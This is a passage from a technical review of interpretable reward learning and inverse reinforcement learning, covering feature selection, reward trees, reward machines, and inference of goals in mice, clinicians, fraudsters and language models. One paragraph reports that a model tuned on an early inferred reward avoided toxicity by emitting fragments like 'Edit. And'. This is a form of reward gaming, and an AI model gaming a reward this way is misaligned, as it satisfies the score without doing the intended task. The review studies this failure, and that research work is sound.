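| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
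| Maximum margin planning, weighted sum | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

Maximum margin planning mispredicted only slightly more actions than FIRL, but its car soon slowed to the lowest speed. In another comparison, a method that adds features by boosting started with a relevant speed feature and matched the expert's average speed exactly, but its car sometimes sped in the right lane. Here the more expressive form improved the fit, although FIRL still mispredicted more than a fifth of the actions.

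*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that FIRL needs discrete states, hand-made components and a reward that conjunctions can express. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popovic and Koltun replaced the conjunctions with a flexible nonlinear function. Their method estimates how relevant each feature is, but no longer gives the user a short list of rules.

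*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) handles continuous states by generating polynomials of the state variables and selecting among them using their correlation with the probability of a trajectory. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds a reward from a few nonlinear functions, using only states from the expert's trajectories. Neither approach requires the user to design features, but a feature can correlate with success without being what the expert wanted.

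### ELEMENTAL

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, use a vision-language model to propose the features and IRL to weight them:

1. The model, GPT-4o, receives the environment's code, a description of the task and images of a demonstration. It writes a Python function that computes named features.
2. A version of maximum entropy IRL fits the weights, using a policy trained on the current reward to estimate the feature counts.
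3. GPT-4o receives the policy's and the expert's feature counts and revises its features. The process runs for three rounds.

The researchers tested this approach on nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations each. They compared it with ordinary IRL and with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward without seeing demonstrations. The table shows results for six of the tasks. Scores are comparable only within a row, and higher is better.

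| Task | IRL | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | Trained on true reward | ELEMENTAL's correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 | 0.99 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 | 0.89 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 | 0.98 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

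ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. The average includes Shadow Hand as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced working code for it. All scores are the best of three runs. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA.

To check whether GPT-4o had memorised published rewards, the team changed the Ant task so that the robot had to run backwards. ELEMENTAL averaged 7.41 over three runs, and EUREKA averaged 3.51. This suggests that the demonstrations added information that the language model didn't already have.

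The Humanoid task shows how a named weight can mislead. After the first round, the weights were 0.693 for forward velocity, −0.107 for uprightness and −0.201 for alignment with the heading. The learned policy's average uprightness was 0.99 out of 1 and the expert's was 0.94, so a lower weight would bring the policy closer to the expert. Someone reading only the weights would wrongly conclude that the expert disliked standing up straight.

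In the second round, GPT-4o rescaled the features and added sideways velocity. The weight on uprightness became +0.253, although the demonstrations hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues say that the final weights match human intuition, but heading alignment still had a negative weight (−0.079). Each round also had only five updates, so the weights may not have converged.

### Decision trees

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns a reward tree from about 600 comparisons, which take a person roughly an hour. The algorithm estimates the quality of each trajectory and spreads it evenly over the steps. It then splits the states and actions into boxes with similar average quality, and prunes the tree with a penalty for each extra box.

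When the comparisons came from the true reward, agents trained on the trees matched the original agent on two of four tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked on two tasks and failed on two.

One failure came in a task where a car had to drive to a randomly placed goal. The tree correctly rewarded getting close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor. The car always started facing right, so most successful trajectories in the data went straight ahead. Because the algorithm spreads credit evenly, it rewarded staying in the corridor as well as reaching the goal. Because the tree was readable, Bewley and Lecue could trace the fault to a particular split.

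In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) train decision trees by gradient descent. Each test in a tree sends an input left or right with some probability. The "soft" reward averages over all the leaves, while the "hard" reward comes from the most probable leaf, so a person can trace the hard reward through a few decisions.

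| Test | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| CartPole, start at edge of track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |
| Grid of handwritten digits, % of best return | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Beam Rider, average score | 237.2 | 189.4 | 323.1 | – |

In CartPole, the agent must keep a pole upright without letting the cart leave the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the tree depended mostly on the pole's angle and had no clear rule about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown could see this in the tree before training a policy. The neural network had the same fault, but they found it only by training a policy and changing the cart's starting position.

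The trees were less readable on harder tasks. The tree for the ten digits had up to 16 leaves, and the researchers found it hard to interpret. In the Atari game Beam Rider, they had to look at example images to guess what each test responded to. These images showed that the tree gave no reward when a yellow flash marked a destroyed enemy, apparently because the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the reward stayed alive but never fired.

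### Tasks that depend on the past

A reward that depends only on the current square can't express "go to G, but only after an errand at (3,4)", because the value of reaching G depends on what happened before. A reward machine adds memory through a finite set of nodes, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. Two nodes are enough here, "errand not done" and "errand done". Entering (3,4) moves the machine to the second node, and reaching G earns a reward only from that node.

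*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers such machines without observing rewards or nodes. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. A logic solver then looks for the smallest machine that satisfies these conditions.

They prove that this recovers the machine, up to differences that don't affect the expert's policy. The proof requires labels for the squares, a limit on the number of nodes, and exact knowledge of the policy over long enough histories. They do not establish how many demonstrations would be enough in practice. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same team, removes the need for labels and lets the algorithm request extensions of particular trajectories.

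*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) replaces the reward with a logical rule that a trajectory either satisfies or breaks. The algorithm was given the rule that a robot must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. From five demonstrations, it had to learn that after stepping in water the robot must dry off before recharging. It searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and found exactly the right one.

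Two rules also combine easily, since the robot has to satisfy both. When numerical rewards are combined, the result depends on their relative sizes. In a simpler version of the task without water, maximum entropy IRL learned a reward that kept the robot out of the lava. When the researchers removed one recharging tile, the robot crossed the lava under the same reward.

The search scores a rule by comparing p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, with q, the probability that random actions would. For n demonstrations,

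score = exp(n × D(p ‖ q)) if p ≥ q, and 0 otherwise

where D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score is (1/q)ⁿ, so the strictest such rule wins.

This can produce false rules, just as Scobee and Sastry's greedy search can produce false walls. Suppose ten recordings on the small grid all follow row 4. They satisfy both the rule "reach G within six steps without entering (3,3)" and a stricter rule that adds "never enter row 2". Random actions satisfy the stricter rule half as often, because half of the ways around the obstacle go below it, through row 2. With ten recordings, the stricter rule therefore scores 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as high, even though row 2 is open. The algorithm can't make this mistake if the stricter rule isn't among the candidates, so the result depends heavily on which candidates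 the user chooses.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduces the search's running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches a much larger class of rules, but still builds them from a few predefined properties.

### Programs and named concepts

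A program can express a goal, as in the kitchen tasks described earlier, or a complete reward function. GRACE, the evolutionary search over reward code, favours programs that score expert states higher than states from random behaviour. It also trains an agent on the best program, then uses the agent's trajectories as new negative examples.

On four simulated robots, agents trained on the reward programs that GRACE generated with GPT-4o earned 3% to 23% less reward than agents trained on the true reward. GRACE did better than adversarial IRL on two of the robots and worse on the other two. Sapora and colleagues needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

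If a program scores well but agents trained with it perform poorly, GRACE can prompt the model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's trajectories. This helps training, but the revised code could include incidental details of the expert's route. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a program is reliable only if its code, variables and features capture the intended task.

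*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for text that scores each response on ten concepts, such as correctness, safety and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. The model learns from preference comparisons and from labels for which response is better on a given concept.

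Choosing the most informative labels made the concept scores accurate sooner, while the accuracy of predicted preferences stayed about the same. The labels came from GPT-4o, so "honesty" in this model means what GPT-4o judged to be honest. Laguna and colleagues also found strong correlations between concepts when the underlying language model had probably seen the test data during its training. These correlations make it harder to attribute a preference to any single concept.

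### When two features explain the same behaviour

Correlated features can make a fitted weight meaningless even if its name is clear. In a version of the small grid with only row 3 open and no obstacle, the expert walks from S to G, which lies against the right-hand wall. The features are the number of steps to the goal and the number of squares between the expert and the wall. Both equal 5 minus the column, so they change together on every possible route.

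The reward for entering a square is a weighted sum of the two distances. Only the sum of the weights affects behaviour, so all the rewards below fit any set of demonstrations equally well. If the goal is instead at (1,3) and the agent starts at (3,3), the agent can walk left to the goal in two steps or stay near the wall until the six steps run out.

| Weight on distance to goal | Weight on distance to wall | Original walk | New task: go to goal | New task: stay near wall |
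|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −1 | −21 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −6 | −4 | −12 |
| 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −3 |
| −2 | +1 | −6 | 5 | −39 |

The third reward sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor. The fourth sends it to the goal, but a reader would also conclude that the expert dislikes being near the wall. The original demonstrations don't support either interpretation.

Regularisation can produce a single answer without showing which weights are correct. A penalty on squared weights splits the weight evenly between the two features, while a penalty on absolute values is the same for the first three rows. Gradient descent that starts with equal weights keeps them equal, because both features always have the same gradient. The fitted weights therefore depend on the algorithm's settings.

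A Bayesian fit at least makes the problem visible, because with independent normal priors of equal width, the demonstrations narrow down the sum of the weights but leave their difference as uncertain as before. The user could also merge the two features into one called "distance to the right-hand end", to avoid claiming more than the data support.

To separate the features, the user needs a situation in which they differ. If the goal moves and a perfectly rational expert walks left, that rules out the third reward but none of the others. The mistakes of a noisily rational expert would further narrow the range of possible weights. Reopening the other rows would also help, because leaving row 3 would then increase the goal distance but not the wall distance. The routes the expert doesn't take would then provide evidence, even if every demonstration stays in row 3. But users can't always rearrange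 the environment, and they may not suspect that two features are interchangeable.

A missing feature is harder to detect. If the user supplies only the distance to the wall, a weight of −1 fits the corridor demonstrations perfectly and suggests that the expert wants to reach the wall. More demonstrations in the corridor can't reveal the mistake. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* proposes asking people to teach the relevant features directly before inferring the reward. People can then teach the distance to the goal, provided someone realises it is missing.

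## Interpreting real behaviour when the true reward is unknown

Nobody knows the true reward of a mouse, a doctor or a fraudster, so researchers need other evidence that an inferred reward is right. Some checks are much harder to pass than others.

### Mice whose goals change

In 2021 Rosenberg and colleagues published recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, where a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink from a port at one dead end, while ten others were not thirsty and had no port. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used the recordings to infer what each group wanted.

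A fixed reward map doesn't suit a mouse that heads for water and then goes home. Their method, which they presented in 2022, lets the reward change from second to second:

rₜ(s) = α₁ₜu₁(s) + α₂ₜu₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map", which assigns every place a number that stays the same over time, and each α is the weight on that map at time t. A prior discourages sudden changes in the weights. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

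Two reward maps were enough to describe the behaviour of the thirsty mice. One had its high value at the water port and the other at the entrance, where the mice lived. The weight on the water map started high and then fell, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the water port. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map, which Ashwood and colleagues called the "explore" map, gave some reward to places throughout the labyrinth, with a very low value at home and a very high one at a spot near it.

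On a simulated 5-by-5 grid, the method recovered the maps and weights that had generated 200 trajectories. On held-out real trajectories, it predicted the mice's choices much better than two versions of maximum entropy IRL with a fixed reward. The second result is good evidence that a fixed reward map is wrong, but it doesn't establish that the passage of time changes the reward. A mouse might go home because it has drunk, which a reward machine could express with two nodes, "not drunk yet" and "drunk". Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to about 200 trips per group, which a clustering algorithm had selected for similarity. If the mice on those trips reached the port at about the same time, both explanations predict nearly the same behaviour. In 2025, Ke, Wu and colleagues published a method for animal behaviour that combines switching rewards with dependence on history. A model of this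 kind could distinguish the two explanations.

The individual maps are also less certain than the total reward. The mouse's behaviour depends only on the maps' weighted sum, and a "home" map and a "water" map can produce the same sum as a "home plus water" map and a "home minus water" map with suitable weights. The method's penalties are the same for both pairs. Ashwood and colleagues also plot the total reward at the port, at home and elsewhere, which avoids this problem.

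The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence, because it could have contradicted the interpretation. For the mice that weren't thirsty, the inferred reward at the port's location was almost the same as the average elsewhere. But the groups differed both in thirst and in whether the port was there, so the comparison can't separate those effects. Moving the port to another dead end would test the water map more directly.

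There is less support for interpreting the explore map as curiosity, because a mouse that just wants to leave home could produce the same map. A curious mouse should also lose interest in places it has just visited, and a map of places can't represent that unless it includes the mouse's history.

### Clinicians whose records are incomplete

Clinicians in intensive care treat low blood pressure with fluids, drugs called vasopressors, or both. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) applies IRL to these decisions. "Batch" means that the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and can't try out treatments.

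Clinicians also act on information that nobody records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. To an IRL algorithm, the doctors appear to choose B 75% of the time in identical situations. Under the noisily rational model, this implies that B's reward is higher than A's by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and that the doctors make a mistake with a quarter of patients. Both conclusions are wrong, yet held-out patients would seem to confirm them, because doctors would choose B for 75% of those patients too.

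Benac and colleagues don't try to recover the missing information. They measure how much of it there would have to be if the clinicians were acting almost optimally:

1. Fit one reward to all the patients, using only the recorded variables.
2. Freeze that reward. For each hospital stay, allow small adjustments to the reward of each treatment, each of which applies in one region of the recorded states.
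3. Look for the smallest adjustments that make the clinicians' actions look nearly optimal. Their total size measures how much information could be missing.

To test the measure, the researchers hid variables from the algorithm. The third and fourth columns of the table give the percentage of actions that the fitted policy matched.

| Data | Variables the algorithm could use | One reward | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
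|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cancer treatment | all but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | time and two others | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Real intensive care | all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Real intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Real intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

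Hiding useful variables increased the size and hiding weak predictors hardly changed it, as should happen. In a simulated navigation task, the size was 1.2 when the algorithm lacked one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it lacked two independent ones.

On the intensive care data, a single reward matched only 63% of the clinicians' actions, even with all 14 clinical variables and the time. Interpreting that reward as the clinicians' goals therefore leaves more than a third of their decisions unexplained. Adjustments to the reward raise the match to about 90%, but the algorithm fits them to the same actions it then matches, so the increase doesn't show that it can predict new actions. With 30 regions and four treatment options, the algorithm can use up to 120 numbers for each stay.

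The size of the adjustments also depends on the assumption that the clinicians acted almost optimally, which Benac and colleagues state openly. Mistakes or differences in habit between doctors would require the same kind of adjustments. A user can therefore treat the measure as a warning that an inferred goal may be unreliable, but can't use it to correct the goal.

### Strategies in payment fraud

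*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies IRL to records from Ant International, a payment company. The data cover about 26 million payments by 1.29 million users. The demonstrations are payment sequences that end in fraud. An action consists of a card, a device, an amount, a waiting time and details such as the country. The state is the history of payments and their outcomes.

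The reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features are products of an outcome and an action, such as "the system rejected the last payment as risky" times "the user changes card but keeps the same device". The same action can therefore have a different reward after a rejection than after a success.

To interpret a real sequence, the researchers compare the reward of each payment with the average over 64 plausible alternatives. In their example, a run of payments scored above average. The fraudster had quickly retried several cards at one fixed amount, then tried again at a lower fixed amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a two-stage rule. Each stage must have at least three payments and two card changes, and the amounts in the second stage must be at least 20% lower. They set these thresholds before counting matches in the validation data.

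| Minimum reduction in amount | Matches among 885 fraudulent sequences | Matches among 1,604 legitimate sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 (4.9%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| 20% | 35 (4.0%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| 30% | 31 (3.5%) | 3 (0.2%) |

The pattern was about 16 times as common in fraud at the 20% threshold. This is the study's best support for its interpretation, because the reward was learned from fraud alone and legitimate customers might have retried their cards in the same way. However, the rule covers only a small share of fraud and comes from one case. The retries are also visible in the payment records, and the study doesn't compare its rule with one an analyst might write from the records alone. It also doesn't test whether fraud analysts agree with the interpretation.

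Even a reliable pattern does not establish the motive. A fraudster who lowers the transaction amount might be trying to find the card's spending limit or to avoid the fraud detector.

The other results concern the learned policy, which generates artificial fraud for training detectors. In a 30-day trial, two live detectors trained with this extra data caught more of the fraud when they flagged the riskiest 2% of payments (43.9% instead of 40.7%, and 44.6% instead of 41.8%). The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses. The products of outcomes and actions seem to matter for this use. Without them, the extra data made the company's main detector slightly worse at ranking payments by risk, while data from the full method made it better. But a policy can be useful even if the reward behind it is wrong. Behavioural cloning, which has no reward, reproduced the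 statistics of real fraud better than the full method on four of five measures.

### Language models as experts

A language model tuned with a reward can also serve as the expert, with its text as the demonstrations. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They paired non-toxic text from the tuned model with toxic text from the original one, and trained a linear layer on the model's internal activations to score the non-toxic text higher.

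The recovered reward classified 84.2% of labelled sentences correctly for the model with 70 million parameters and 88.5% for the one with 410 million. When the tuning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward scored 50%, no better than guessing. A good recovered reward worked about as well as the original reward for tuning new copies of the smaller model. It cut the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the original reward cut it to 6.7%.

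These accuracy figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the true reward used in tuning. The recovered rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't be exact copies of it. The choice of pairs also gave the algorithm information about which property to recover.

Later studies used other measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a distribution over rewards, while Beigi and colleagues fit a single reward network.

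| Study | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | classifying a sentence as toxic or not | 84.2–88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues, toxicity | scoring the tuned model's text above the original's | 75.2–77.3% |
| Bou and colleagues, helpfulness | the same | 72.5–72.9% |
| Beigi and colleagues | ranking two responses as the known reward does | 83.8–87.8% |

Only the last row compares the recovered reward with the true one. Beigi and colleagues also found that 89% to 93% of the responses in the top 10% under one reward were also in the top 10% under the other. This overlap matters because training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring responses.

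Bou and colleagues show that a reward's accuracy can be a poor guide to how a model tuned on it will behave. They fitted the reward distribution in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last. A single round predicted pairs about as well as all five (76.0% and 75.2%). But a model tuned on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", while models tuned on later rounds' rewards wrote fluent text.

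The distribution narrows over the five rounds, which the paper takes as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. However, the paper's approximation treats the weights as independent, so if two features are interchangeable, it would make each weight look nearly certain when only their sum is.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of texts that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They require the tuned model's text to score higher by a wider margin in those pairs, and prove that this leaves fewer possible rewards. The proof doesn't guarantee that the true reward is among them, because enforcing the margin would exclude it if the tuned model's text really was worse in one of the pairs.

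Treating text as demonstrations has further limits:

- These methods treat a whole response as one action, so they can't explain how a model works towards a goal over several turns. A bonus that depends only on the prompt also has no effect on the choice of response, so nobody can infer it.
- They learn from differences between two models. If both models always write grammatically, the comparison reveals nothing about how much either one values grammar.
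- A linear reward is readable only if its features are. Joselowitz and colleagues defend their linear form on the grounds that each feature has a clear meaning, but their features are internal activations, which people can't read directly.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, started with a reward that people can interpret. They asked language models which of eight things a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserves one star. They then used a psychological model of politeness to explain the answers with three weights, on being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

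The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline. A better test was to prompt the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good. The weights then shifted as expected for models from all three companies tested, and by more than they do for people given the same goals. This supports the claim that the weights track these values, although other values could still influence the models' ordinary answers.

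### Which checks can refute an interpretation

If dynamic IRL couldn't recover goal maps from simulated mice, there would be little reason to trust it on real ones. But success wouldn't show that real mice choose the way the method assumes, because the simulated mice are programmed to choose that way. Simulating mice that choose differently, such as ones that go home only after drinking, would show how misleading the maps become when the assumption is wrong.

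Held-out prediction tests an interpretation against the real expert's behaviour and can refute one that predicts worse than a rival. It ruled out the fixed reward maps for the mice. But when the records omit relevant information, it can support the wrong interpretation, as in the blood pressure example. The choice of rival also matters, because nearly any sensible model predicts better than one with random weights.

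Agreement with experts mostly makes an interpretation plausible. Ashwood and colleagues expected the water port to be rewarding for thirsty mice, so finding a reward there was reassuring but not surprising. They had no such expectation for the other group, so this check gives the least support to the explore map, their most novel finding. Disagreement isn't decisive either, because people can be wrong about why they act. Experts are more useful when they identify something specific that the model lacks. If a clinician says "we could see that the patient was confused", researchers can look for that missing variable.

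Interventions can separate explanations that fit all the existing data. On the small grid, detours alone hardly distinguish a wall at (3,3) from a large penalty for entering that square. If we add obstacles at (3,2) and (3,4), every six-step route to the goal must cross (3,3), so a single successful trip rules out the wall. We learn less if the expert stays at S, because there may be a wall at (3,3) or the penalty may be so large that the goal isn't worth the trip.

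Researchers can intervene by moving a water port or rewriting a prompt, but they can't withhold treatment from patients to see what the clinicians value. The payment company can intervene because it decides which payments to reject. The fraud reward contains weights for what a fraudster does after a rejection, so it predicts how fraudsters would respond if the company changed its rejection rules. If their response differed from the prediction, at least some of those weights would be wrong, or the fraudsters would have changed what they wanted.
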